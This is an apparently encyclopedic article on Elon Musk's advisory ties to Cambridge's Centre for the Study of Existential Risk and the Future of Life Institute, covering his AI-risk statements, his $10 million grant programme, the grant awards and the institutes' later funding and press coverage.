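# Elon Musk as adviser to the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

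## The two organisations and Musk's first warnings about AI

In 2014 and 2015 two young organisations concerned with human extinction listed Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, among their advisers. They were the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit in the United States. Musk also pledged $10 million to FLI for research grants, signed its open letters, and spoke about artificial intelligence in interviews and at events that neither organisation ran. Advising, giving, signing and speaking are separate activities, and none implies the others, though they are easy to confuse because Musk did all four.

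An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. A war or plague that killed millions would not count if the survivors could eventually recover.

### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

CSER grew out of a taxi ride in Copenhagen in 2011. The philosopher Huw Price was on his way to a conference dinner and shared the car with Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to found Skype. *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015) reports that when Price asked Tallinn what he did these days, Tallinn said he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to take the dangers of AI more seriously. He told Price that in his pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price later told the University of Cambridge that he had been intrigued to hear this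 worry from someone "with his feet so firmly on the ground in the industry".

At Cambridge, Price introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society, who had been writing about catastrophic risk since *Our Final Century* in 2003. The three agreed to set up a centre, and its website went live in June 2012. CSER's *About us* quotes the founders' aim of steering "a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources" towards making sure that the human species has a long-term future. Tallinn came to the project concerned about AI, and under Rees's influence its topics soon included synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering too.

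The centre had almost no research staff for its first three years. In April 2015 Hebden described it as a network of worried people that did not yet exist as a physical place. Tallinn had provided the initial funding, as The Independent reported in 2013. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh joined in November 2012 to build the organisation up and became its executive director. By spring 2015 he had raised enough from grants and individual donors to hire three postdoctoral researchers, the first of whom started that September. Musk had become an adviser at least a year earlier. On 1 September 2014 a University of Auckland blog post, *Sir Martin Rees on the Global Village Idiots* (2014), mentioned him as an adviser alongside Stephen Hawking.

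In Hebden's account, many of CSER's meetings concerned biology, which readers who knew the centre only through Musk were unlikely to realise. In September 2014 it co-organised a meeting on existential risk with Germany, which led to two workshops, one on managing risk in biotechnology and one on research into flu transmission. In March 2015 it opened a monthly seminar with a debate on experiments that had made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible between ferrets. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch estimated that such work would cause, on average, 2,000 deaths or more for each year a single laboratory did it. He multiplied a small chance of escape by the death toll of a pandemic that could kill over a billion people. Derek Smith, who had co-written one of the original studies, answered that without the research nobody would know which mutations to watch for or whether existing vaccines would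 work.

### The Future of Life Institute

Tallinn was again among the founders of FLI, which had five. The others were Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; Meia Chita-Tegmark, who studied autism at Boston University; Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; and Viktoriya Krakovna, then a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard. They came together in March 2014, although FLI's *Our history* dates the founding to May, when they introduced the institute to the public.

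The launch took place on the evening of 24 May in an MIT lecture hall, where the actor Alan Alda chaired a panel on the benefits and risks of future technology. According to Tegmark (2014), *FLI launch event @ MIT*, the geneticist George Church covered synthetic biology, Ting Wu personal genetics, Andrew McAfee the economy, the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek near-term AI and autonomous weapons, and Tallinn AI in the long term. A week later CSER welcomed FLI in *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) and quoted its mission to "catalyze and support research and initiatives for safeguarding life" and to develop optimistic visions of the future. In practice FLI leaned towards outreach and bringing people together, and left most of the research to others.

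FLI was, if anything, smaller than CSER. Volunteers ran it and Krakovna coordinated them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *About us*. The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) still described it as "volunteer-run" on 12 January and placed Musk on its scientific advisory board. Despite its size, FLI had just held a conference in Puerto Rico that drew senior people from Google, DeepMind and several leading universities.

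### Advisers and directors

A nonprofit's board of directors is legally responsible for the organisation, controls its money and appoints whoever runs it. An advisory board has no such authority. Its members lend their advice, their names or both, and the organisation can ignore the advice. FLI's current directors are its five founders, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Our people*, and Musk is not one of them. The directors and policy staff decide FLI's policy positions. The Future of Life Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that donors have no say in these positions, except for Tallinn, who has also sat on the board since the founding. CSER is part of a university, so it is not a separate charity with its own directors.

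People in the field sometimes called advisers "board members". When Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, an older research group on the same subject, announced the MIT launch, it called Tallinn, Church, Alda and Wilczek "board members" of FLI, though only Tallinn is a director. CSER itself described the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of its advisers, as a "CSER board member". Anyone who read in 2014 or 2015 that Musk was "on the board" could easily have thought he was one of the people in charge.

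Before CSER had done any research, Price granted that talk of extinction by machine can sound like science fiction, which serious scholars avoid. If some of the risks are real, he argued, that avoidance is itself dangerous because it keeps competent people from finding out. He told the university's news office that Cambridge could help by lending the subject academic respectability. CSER chose its advisers for a similar reason. In 2015 Price told Hebden that it had picked extremely well-respected people for its advisory board "to counter any perception of flakiness".

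This argument has some merit, since Price first took AI risk seriously because of who Tallinn was. But a reputation earned in one field is weak evidence about another, and a board chosen for the respect it commands shows mainly that respected people were willing to join it. Price thought the plan was working, and said AI risk had become far more mainstream in two years, "partly thanks to CSER". CSER's share of the credit is hard to check, because the founders of DeepMind and the team behind IBM's Watson had also been voicing worries in the months before he said this, and they would have moved opinion whether or not Cambridge had eminent advisers.

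The names did not bring in money by themselves either. Ó hÉigeartaigh complained of a "misconception" that a university automatically funds a centre that has famous people attached to it. Advisers could also have real work to do. When CSER welcomed the philosopher Peter Singer and the computer scientist Stuart Russell to its board, it said that Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, would guide its researchers' work on developing advanced AI safely, but it named no such task for Singer.

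### The same people on both lists

CSER and FLI shared some advisers. By May 2014 Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were on CSER's advisory board, as Moss (2014) noted on the Cambridge philosophy faculty's website. In January 2015 CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) listed Hawking and Musk among "our advisors", and Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* listed both men, with Rees, Church and Bostrom, as members of FLI's scientific advisory board.

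| Person | At CSER | At FLI |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | co-founder | co-founder and director |
| Martin Rees | co-founder | scientific advisory board, per Gizmodo |
| Max Tegmark | advisory board, per Moss | co-founder and director |
| Stephen Hawking | advisory board, per Moss | scientific advisory board, per The Register |
| Nick Bostrom | adviser, per CSER | scientific advisory board, per Gizmodo |
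| George Church | adviser, per CSER | scientific advisory board, per Gizmodo |
| Stuart Russell | advisory board, per Moss | advisory board |
| Elon Musk | adviser, per CSER | scientific advisory board, per The Register |

One man had co-founded both institutes, the leading founder of FLI was advising CSER, and CSER helped to organise FLI's conference in Puerto Rico. Musk's two advisory roles therefore look more like a single connection to a small group of people than a sign that each institute had separately convinced him.

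Tallinn is the link that the press mostly overlooked. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, called him arguably the technology investor who had done the most about the threat from AI, and "much more obscure" than Musk. Each man had made a fortune from an internet company in the early 2000s and had invested early in DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in January 2014. According to Kahn, investing in DeepMind was what first alarmed them both about AI.

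### What Musk said in 2014

Musk's stake in DeepMind came up in an interview with the business channel CNBC on 17 June 2014. He had also invested in Vicarious, a San Francisco company whose co-founder wanted to build a computer that "thinks like a person", except that it would not need to eat or sleep. Musk said he was not after a return but liked "to just keep an eye on what's going on" (Weiss, *Elon Musk*, 2014). He brought up the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer system turns on humanity, and said people should try to make sure the outcomes were good. Asked which of the dangers people could do something about, he said he did not know.

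Roger McNamee, a co-founder of the investment firm Elevation Partners, thought the worry was misplaced. He told CNBC that governments were spying on everyone and starting wars they could not win, and that there was a good chance people would pollute the earth beyond repair before "any of this AI stuff" worked. Musk's remarks in June did little to answer this objection about priorities, because he did not say how AI would cause harm or estimate when.

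At the start of August 2014, Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about what happens once machines surpass humans in general intelligence. He wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", as quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*. He also suggested *Our Final Invention*, in which James Barrat argues that such machines could threaten human existence. The tweet soon brought CSER press attention. On 5 August, CSER's *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014) reported that news outlets covering the tweet had remarked on how few research centres studied the problem, and had named the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER.

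By early October, Musk was making an argument closer to Bostrom's. *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) reports him saying that AI was advancing faster than anyone realised, and that the case to fear was a machine engaged in "recursive self-improvement" whose "utility function" was detrimental to humanity. Recursive self-improvement means that a program rewrites itself to be more capable, then uses that added capability to do so again. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good had called the result an "intelligence explosion". A utility function is the measure of success that a system tries to maximise. On this account, the machine harms people without malice, because the goal it pursues leaves them out. This argument is much more precise than *The Terminator*, and researchers at CSER or FLI would have recognised it.

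Musk gave the warning that most people remember on 24 October 2014, when an audience member at an MIT aerospace conference asked him about AI. He said that people should be very careful with it, and that if he had to guess at the biggest existential threat, "it's probably that". He was increasingly inclined to favour "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level", which answered a question that had stumped him in June. He then said that with AI "we're summoning the demon", and compared its makers to the man in the stories who has the pentagram and the holy water and is sure he can control the demon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* quoted him as saying that HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" by comparison.

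Musk had hedged his claim about the biggest threat twice in one sentence, with "guess" and "probably". Some press coverage made him sound more certain. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) described him as warning "in no uncertain terms", and the headline of Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) presented the threat as fact, although the article quoted the guess. Musk was speaking only for himself, in an unprepared answer at an aerospace event. But within about a week CSER put the passage on its website, including the references to the demon and pentagram, and mentioned that he had joined its advisory board several months earlier.

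## What the organisations' own pages show about the adviser roles

### When Musk joined

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published an undated notice welcoming Musk to its advisory board. CSER's most specific statement about the timing is from the end of October 2014, when it wrote that he had joined "several months ago". He was on the board by 1 September, when a University of Auckland post mentioned him. The post's writer had found out about CSER from a TED talk by Rees, so Musk's name was probably already on the centre's website.

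The welcome notice also mentions that Musk had "highlighted the potential risks from advanced AI" and links to an example. If the link led to the CNBC interview of 17 June 2014, or to anything he said later, CSER welcomed him sometime in the eleven weeks between that interview and the Auckland post.

CSER's item about the "nukes" tweet, dated 5 August, falls inside those eleven weeks. It called Bostrom a "CSER board member" and described Musk only as the founder of Tesla and SpaceX, which could mean that Musk had not joined yet. But the item was only a few lines long and CSER's main link to the story was Bostrom's book, so CSER may have left Musk's role out. If he joined after 5 August, fewer than three months had passed by the end of October, which is short for "several months". June or July therefore seems slightly more likely than August.

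Although these dates are approximate, they show that Musk was already an adviser to CSER when he talked about summoning the demon, so the centre did not recruit him because of that remark. He had also been an adviser there for at least four months when he pledged money to FLI.

The order at FLI is less clear. The earliest known listing is in The Register, which placed him on the scientific advisory board on 12 January 2015, three days before FLI announced his $10 million pledge. In FLI's *November 2014 Newsletter*, Jesse Galef (2014) recommended three articles featuring Musk and gave him no title, but introduced Rees as an "FLI advisory board member". This is weak evidence that Musk joined in December or early January, because Galef gave no title to Russell, Bostrom or Hawking either. All three were on the board by mid-January, and they and Musk are unlikely to have all joined in the intervening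 seven weeks. FLI may have made Musk an adviser first and asked him for money later, or both arrangements may have come out of the same conversations.

### A biography without duties

CSER's welcome notice gives Musk's positions at SpaceX and Tesla and describes his work on renewable energy and affordable space flight. It adds that he had spoken about the duty of technology leaders to tackle global risks. It does not mention anything he would do for the centre.

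The Future of Life Institute's biography page for Musk matches the Cambridge centre's nearly word for word, except that FLI calls him "founder" of SpaceX as well as its chief executive and uses the American spelling of "colonization". One institute probably copied the other, or both used a supplied text, so at least one took on a celebrity adviser without writing its own account of why it wanted him. Neither version has a date that would show which came first.

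The missing job description means less than it seems to, because both institutes normally announced advisers by their credentials. Russell was the exception. The CSER notice that gave him a task gave none for Singer, introducing him through his books and his work in bioethics. When Francesca Rossi joined FLI's scientific advisory board in January 2015, the institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) described her only as a professor of computer science, president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence and an editor of a leading AI journal.

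It is easier to guess what Rossi or Singer might be asked about than what Musk might be. His biography is mostly about cars, solar power and rockets. Its one sentence on global risk is about things he had said in public, so the notice presents him as someone whose warnings people would hear. CSER might also have thought his plans for settling other planets were relevant, since a colony could outlive a disaster on Earth, but the notice does not make that connection.

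### Musk at FLI's events

Musk's recorded activity with the Future of Life Institute (FLI) began at the Puerto Rico conference, which FLI lists as its first and dates to 2–5 January 2015. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015) confirms that he took part and that Tallinn paid for the event. The participants produced a paper on research priorities for technical, legal, economic and ethical problems. They also produced an open letter supporting that research, which Musk signed.

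Musk made his pledge on 15 January. In FLI's announcement, republished in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, he explained that leading AI researchers were saying AI safety was important, and said "I agree with them". By his own account, then, he was acting on what the researchers had told him, although a title like "scientific adviser" suggests that he would be advising them.

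His name next appeared on FLI's open letter of 27 July 2015 calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons* (Huddleston, 2015), published in Fortune, described him as one of many signatories.

A photograph on Helena's *Max Tegmark* page shows Musk on an FLI panel about artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Tegmark led the discussion, and the other panellists included Russell, Bostrom, Tallinn, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The caption gives no place or date, but the line-up matches the panel on superintelligence at FLI's Beneficial AI conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, California.

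In August 2017, Musk joined the heads of about 100 companies from 26 countries in a letter urging the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons. Kumar (2017) named him first in the *FLI August, 2017 Newsletter* and identified him by his companies, "Tesla, SpaceX, OpenAI".

Musk could have done all of this without being an adviser. Thousands of people signed the January 2015 letter, and the 2017 letter was for company founders and chief executives. FLI had invited people from Google and DeepMind to Puerto Rico because of their work. By the time of the Asilomar panel, Musk was a co-founder of OpenAI and the main donor to FLI's grant programme, and either role would explain his seat on the panel.

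There is no record of Musk commenting on the research priorities or on a draft policy statement, which an adviser might have been asked to do. When FLI wrote the pause letter in 2023, its staff consulted at least one adviser, Russell, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Tegmark said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that Musk had no part in the drafting. One letter written eight years later is weak evidence about 2015, but it fits the rest of the record, in which FLI sought Russell's expertise and Musk's signature.

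### How the organisations used his name

CSER emphasised Musk's adviser title more than FLI did. Its headline on 15 January 2015 called the donor "CSER advisor Elon Musk", and the first sentence repeated the phrase. The money was going to FLI, which would run the grant competition, so CSER had no direct share in it. CSER had helped to organise the conference, and its researchers could apply for grants like anyone else, but Musk's title let it present the donation as news about one of its own people.

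FLI seldom used the adviser title and got its publicity from the press instead. In the November 2014 newsletter, Galef recommended three articles, from the Financial Times, Computerworld and The New York Times, and noted that the Financial Times article discussed groups such as FLI and included the views of Musk and Bostrom. The newsletter thus presented FLI's work alongside Musk's opinions without indicating that he advised the institute. A week after Musk's pledge, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) listed eight publications that had covered it, including Wired, Mashable and Fast Company.

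In the donation announcement, FLI wrote that its scientific advisory board "includes AI-researchers Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi", but did not mention that Musk, the donor, also sat on it. FLI had good reason to name those two, because it wanted AI researchers to apply for the grants and respected colleagues would reassure them more than Musk could. CSER's notice of the same day gave Musk's title at CSER but did not mention his place at FLI. Accepting money from an adviser is common among charities and need not be improper, but it matters to anyone judging how independent the two roles were. Readers had to find the connection by looking up the full list of board members on FLI's website.

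By 2017, CSER had also presented Musk without the adviser title. Its page advertising an event for *Life 3.0*, Tegmark's book on the future of AI, quoted Musk calling the book a "compelling guide" and listed his positions at SpaceX and Tesla in the same words as FLI's biography. Bostrom's endorsement on the page was credited with only his Oxford post and his own book. Endorsements usually come from the publisher, so CSER may not have chosen the wording, but both men had been advisers to CSER and to FLI, which Tegmark led.

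In January 2023, the Swedish anti-racist magazine Expo reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by Nya Dagbladet, a far-right media outlet, under a headline that combined "Musk" with "pro-nazi". FLI had dropped the proposal in November 2022, after checking the applicant's background, and had paid nothing. In an official statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tegmark called the headline's reference to Musk "unfair and misleading". He wrote that Musk was one of many prominent supporters and "plays no role in our grantmaking decisions".

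Tegmark's complaint was reasonable, since nothing in the reporting connected Musk to the offer. But Tegmark called Musk a supporter when FLI still listed him as an external adviser, as VICE World News noted in its report. The denial also covered only grants, which an advisory board would not normally decide, and left open whether Musk advised FLI on anything else.

### The end of the listings

Musk stayed on FLI's list of advisers for about eight years. A March 2022 copy of Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* article listed him as one of the 14 members of the scientific advisory board, and the VICE report shows he was still listed in early 2023. By November 2026, FLI's people page listed only its five directors and its staff, with no outside advisers. It also linked to its past volunteers and to a community of AI safety researchers.

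FLI therefore seems to have removed the whole category, and Musk's departure may have had nothing to do with him. Another possible reason is that he now runs an AI company, xAI, which would make him an awkward adviser because FLI does not accept donations from AI companies. FLI has not publicly given a reason. His biography page was still online in October 2025 and March 2026, after the list was gone. It did not mention an advisory role and still gave the carmaker's name as Tesla Motors, which the company dropped in 2017. It looks more like a page that nobody had deleted than a sign of a continuing tie.

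The gap in the record is much longer at CSER. The centre called Musk an adviser in January 2015, but ten years later its team page did not list him on the advisory board. Bostrom, Tegmark, Church, Russell and Singer were also absent, and Hawking had died in 2018. Of the eight people who linked CSER with FLI in 2014 and 2015, only Rees and Tallinn, both founders of the centre, were on the later board.

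The 15 members in 2025 included CSER's director and deputy director, along with the former British defence secretary Des Browne and Mami Mizutori, who had led the United Nations' work on disaster risk. CSER now had full-time staff and projects on biology and the environment, so it could make more use of such people than the small network of 2014 could have. It had replaced nearly all of its early advisers, so Musk's removal is hard to read as a judgement on him.

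CSER's published history is more ambiguous. CSER writes that its founders "were joined by an international advisory panel including academics like Stephen Hawking". This does not mention Musk, but he is not an academic. CSER also says there that it helped establish long-term AI safety as a field, and cites the Puerto Rico conference and the open letter that followed. It omits the $10 million grant programme, which it had announced under Musk's name within two weeks of the conference. CSER wrote or revised the page in 2023 or later, since it refers to an institute that Cambridge launched that year. By then CSER had its own research to point to and less need of a famous adviser, though it may also have preferred not to mention him.

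### Contact outside the public record

An adviser can help an organisation without appearing on its website. Musk could have telephoned Tegmark, introduced Price to other donors or commented on a draft by email without any public notice. He must have had some private contact with the Future of Life Institute, because nobody pledges $10 million to an institute without first talking to the people who run it. What they discussed beyond the money is unknown.

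It is also unclear whether either board ever met as a group. By 2025 CSER's board had a secretary, Clare Arnstein, which suggests formal meetings. No similar evidence survives from 2014, when the centre had almost no staff and its advisers lived on two continents. Minutes or letters from that year would reveal much more about Musk's role than the web pages do.

In April 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk testified that his worries about AI crystallised at a 2015 meeting with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google (Fortune, 2026). Page predicted that AI would bring utopia and, by Musk's account, called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital forms of life. Musk told the jury that this was the reason OpenAI existed. Yet by 2015 he had already been on CSER's advisory board for at least four months and had compared AI to a demon in front of an audience at MIT. The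 meeting with Page may well have hardened his views, but it cannot have first brought him to CSER. He also had a motive to emphasise OpenAI's founding, since OpenAI was the defendant.

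## What grant and funding records show about Musk's money

Musk's funding is much better documented than his advice. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) issued a call for research proposals on 22 January 2015, a week after he pledged the $10 million. According to its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), about $6 million would be awarded in a first round, and later rounds would focus on the areas that proved most successful. Small teams could apply for roughly $100,000 to $500,000, and a new centre for AI policy could apply for up to $1.5 million.

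Nearly 300 applicants sent in a short summary by 1 March. A panel assembled by FLI invited some of them to submit full proposals by 17 May. Outside experts, whose names FLI kept confidential, reviewed these, and a panel met in late June to make the final choice. FLI announced 37 winners on 1 July.

The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists the grant winners. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University wanted AI systems to explain their decisions to people. Heather Roff was to study human control of AI-driven weapons, and Michael Webb of Stanford was to study the effects of AI on the economy. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute planned to work on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Of these four projects, only Fallenstein's comes close to the danger Musk had described at MIT.

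Musk's money reached the winners through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that pays out grants the account holder recommends. FLI recommended the grants, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which ran the fund, paid them.

### Musk's conditions

Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that also funded the first round, gives the fullest account of the terms of Musk's funding. His contribution to that round was capped at $6 million from the start, and FLI had to spread it evenly over three years.

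The yearly limit made it hard for FLI to fund short projects without leaving later money unspent. If FLI had given $300,000 of the first year's money to one-year projects, it would have had $300,000 with no project to spend it on in each of the next two years, and $600,000 of the $6 million would have gone unused. Open Philanthropy's grant could cover the shorter projects, and its staff persuaded many applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

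Open Philanthropy gave $1,186,000, which brought the total to $7,186,000 with Musk's $6 million. FLI put the awards at "about $7 million", which is consistent with that total. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) puts them at "nearly $7m", which would mean that FLI left more than $186,000 unspent. The yearly limit could have caused that, or Oxford may have rounded loosely. Based on the full amounts given, Musk paid for about five-sixths of the round.

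FLI held back the other $4 million of the pledge. According to Wikipedia, ten researchers shared $2 million in a second round in 2018. Even if Musk's pledge paid for that entire round, the two rounds used no more than $8 million of his $10 million.

### The grant to Oxford and Cambridge

The largest award was $1.5 million, the most that FLI had offered for a centre and about a fifth of the round. It went to a joint venture between Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and CSER at Cambridge. Musk was advising CSER at the time, so his gift to one organisation he advised helped pay for a grant to the other. Oxford named only Musk in its headline but also credited Open Philanthropy in the text, as CSER did in its notice.

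It is unclear how much of the money reached Cambridge. Bostrom led the project, and most of the work that Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, lists came from Oxford, including two workshops and a paper on AI systems that people can safely interrupt. The only item under Cambridge's name is the creation of another institute, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. CSER had developed the proposal for it, according to a Future of Life Institute news release.

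Bostrom and Tallinn also had ties on both sides, and two other FLI advisers, Russell and Rossi, won grants of their own. An outsider could reasonably ask whether FLI was giving Musk's money to its friends.

The connections do not prove favouritism. Very few groups in 2015 studied the long-term policy problems of AI, and these were two of the best known, so a fair contest could easily have ended the same way. But in *An International Request for Proposals*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) told centre applicants to expect significant feedback on their initial proposals, which project applicants would generally not get. Neither that page nor the call for proposals contains a rule for applicants who advised FLI, though FLI may have had an unpublished one.

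### How well the safeguards worked

The main safeguard was the review by outside experts and a panel, and Musk has no recorded part in either. Open Philanthropy read first-round applications, attended the final panel meeting, and was "pleased" with the panel's decisions. It judged that the panel had chosen proposals on quality, without unduly favouring mainstream academics or people already working on AI safety. Bostrom was already working on AI safety, so this judgement bears directly on the Oxford-Cambridge grant.

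Open Philanthropy was well informed but hardly neutral. It had put more than $1 million into the round, and one of its advisers, Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, sat on the panel. FLI's staff also reviewed Open Philanthropy's account before publication.

A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy published a second, more reserved review. It was based on the views of two staff members, one of whom, Daniel Dewey, had helped FLI run the competition. Some applicants had worried about who was on the panel, but Open Philanthropy gave no details. It thought it probably would not have funded any of the six policy and strategy projects directly, and that some might have gone ahead without the programme. It had not studied the six in depth and did not name them. The Oxford-Cambridge centre was almost certainly one of them, since FLI had asked for a centre on AI policy.

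The second review makes Open Philanthropy's influence easier to trace than Musk's, although Musk gave five times as much money. Amodei argued for 11 proposals to go through to the second round, and 10 did. Four of them won grants, and Open Philanthropy believed they would probably have failed without his support. It also estimated that about eight of the 37 winning projects had been below the cut-off before it offered its money. Judging by their first-year reports, six of those eight were going fairly well. There is no comparable list of projects that owed their grants to Musk's opinion.

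Most of Open Philanthropy's complaints were about how FLI communicated and planned. FLI had given it an estimate of how many first-round proposals were high quality, but Open Philanthropy's staff found "significantly fewer very strong proposals" than the estimate implied. They attributed this to FLI both asking Open Philanthropy for money and helping it judge the applications.

FLI had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some applicants thought sums that small hardly justified writing a long proposal, and several considered withdrawing. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out, and why the winners included little work on deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI. Open Philanthropy thought that more planning, a slower schedule and more advice from AI researchers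 would have helped. It called these problems minor compared with what FLI had achieved in six months, and accepted the blame for a misunderstanding over the announcement of its own grant.

### How far FLI relied on Musk later

Musk's pledge was more than twenty times the cost of the activities FLI planned for 2016, which were a news service, a campaign against investment in nuclear weapons, a conference and some travel. These would cost about $420,000 in total, based on figures in a later grant write-up from Open Philanthropy, which contributed $100,000. But Musk had given his money for research, so FLI still had to find other funding for its running costs.

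Musk's foundation later gave FLI another $4 million, almost certainly in 2021. Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s $5.7B donation in 2021 was given to The Musk Foundation* dates the gift to 2022, but it drew on a Bloomberg report about the foundation's tax filing for 2021. FLI also declared no gifts above €20,000 for 2022 in the German parliament's lobby register, according to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023). The gift equals the amount that FLI had held back from the 2015 pledge, which may be a coincidence.

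In the same year, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave FLI a much larger donation than Musk's in Shiba Inu, a token that had started as a joke. Bordelon (2024), in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*, valued the donation at $660 million, the higher of two common figures. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin questions political pivot by AI safety group* reports that FLI sold the tokens for roughly $500 million. Buterin had expected $10 million to $25 million, because he thought there were too few buyers for more. Musk's $4 million was less than 1 per cent of what FLI raised from the sale.

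FLI's accounts for the following years show that very little of its funding could have come from Musk. The table lists grants from a related foundation and large transfers of investments separately from FLI's other donations.

| Year | Total contributions | Investments or related foundation | All other gifts | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4,874,714 | $4,250,000 | $624,714 | $16,317,712 |
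| 2024 | $21,136,620 | $21,050,000 | $86,620 | $17,399,051 |
| 2025 | $45,234,659 | $45,197,838 | $36,821 | $46,191,762 |

The first two rows come from the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* and the third from its *Financial Statements*. In 2025 the related foundation was the Lightcone Foundation, which shares a board member with FLI. If Musk gave anything directly to FLI that year, it was at most $36,821, out of a budget of about $46.2 million. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) also shows that Lightcone's grant leaves less than €40,000 for all other donors, but this is only partly independent confirmation because FLI supplied both sets of figures.

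Lightcone's money appears to have come originally from FLI. Kindora, a database of charities, lists a grant of $162,587,667 from FLI to establish Lightcone. Kindora's date of 2025 for the grant must be wrong, because FLI gave away only $26.7 million that year. FLI had just $11.6 million in net assets at the start of 2023, so it must have made the transfer before then. The most likely source of the money is Buterin's donation, part of which FLI describes as an endowment. FLI's accounts do not list Lightcone's own donors, so a gift from Musk to Lightcone cannot be ruled out, but nothing suggests that he made one.

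CSER kept receiving money from FLI after Musk was no longer an important donor. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) records a $1 million grant that helped CSER create a five-year post for its director. By 2023, Buterin's fortune was funding FLI.

### Whether the money bought influence

Musk's conditions fixed how much FLI could award in the 2015 programme and when, and they put short projects at a disadvantage. He does not seem to have set the research agenda, because the participants in Puerto Rico had drawn up their list of priorities before he made the pledge. His money also did not confine FLI to AI, as the nuclear weapons campaign of 2016 shows.

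On its *Finances* page, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) denies that any past or current donor except Tallinn affects its policy positions, and this covers Musk. The page also lists Anthropic and "Elon Musk's SpaceXAI", his AI company, among the companies whose donations FLI refuses. An earlier version had the same rule but named no AI companies. The rule applies to companies, so it would not obviously stop FLI from accepting another donation from Musk himself or his foundation.

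A denial from the organisation that took the money is weak evidence by itself, but Buterin's case gives it some support. He was by far FLI's largest donor, and according to The Block he objected when FLI turned towards political campaigning, worried about where large, well-funded, coordinated political action could lead. FLI evidently had not let him choose its strategy, and Musk had given it far less.

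Buterin's gift came without conditions, though, and FLI already had the money when he complained. Musk had more leverage between 2015 and 2021, when FLI was small and could hope for a second donation from him. An institute in that position may avoid criticising a donor without being asked to, and its accounts would look the same whether or not it had held back.

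## What press coverage and critics show about the field's public image

In one week of January 2015, the press had two stories about Musk and FLI: the open letter on AI research he had signed, and his $10 million pledge. Readers learned different things about the institute depending on whether reporters mentioned his place on its advisory board, his money, his signature or his earlier warnings.

### January 2015

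Gizmodo's blog io9 led with the news that Hawking and Musk had signed the letter, then wrote that FLI's scientific advisory board "boasts such figures" as the two of them. The writer had also signed and told readers how to add their names. The blog presented the board as a reason to take the letter seriously, which is the effect Price had wanted from CSER's advisers.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* led with the donation. It said Musk had given the money to help save the world, "or so he thinks", and that FLI "isn't just some social club for rich weirdos", citing the presence of Hawking and the actor Morgan Freeman on its scientific advisory board. An actor's place on that board is poor evidence that the science is sound. The newspaper did not mention that Musk was on the board too, so it presented him only as a donor.

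IBTimes UK reported Musk's signature on the letter alongside his remarks about AI, but did not mention his role as an adviser. It quoted the letter's hopes for "robust and beneficial" AI, but also quoted Hawking on "the end of the human race" and repeated Musk's comparisons of AI to a demon and to nuclear weapons. World Book's *Scientists and Tech Leaders Warn of Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2015) introduced the letter through Musk and Hawking, then turned immediately to science fiction about machines that conquer humanity. An Upstart Business Journal headline, which Wikipedia lists, referred to "apocalyptic undertones" in a "letter signed by Elon Musk".

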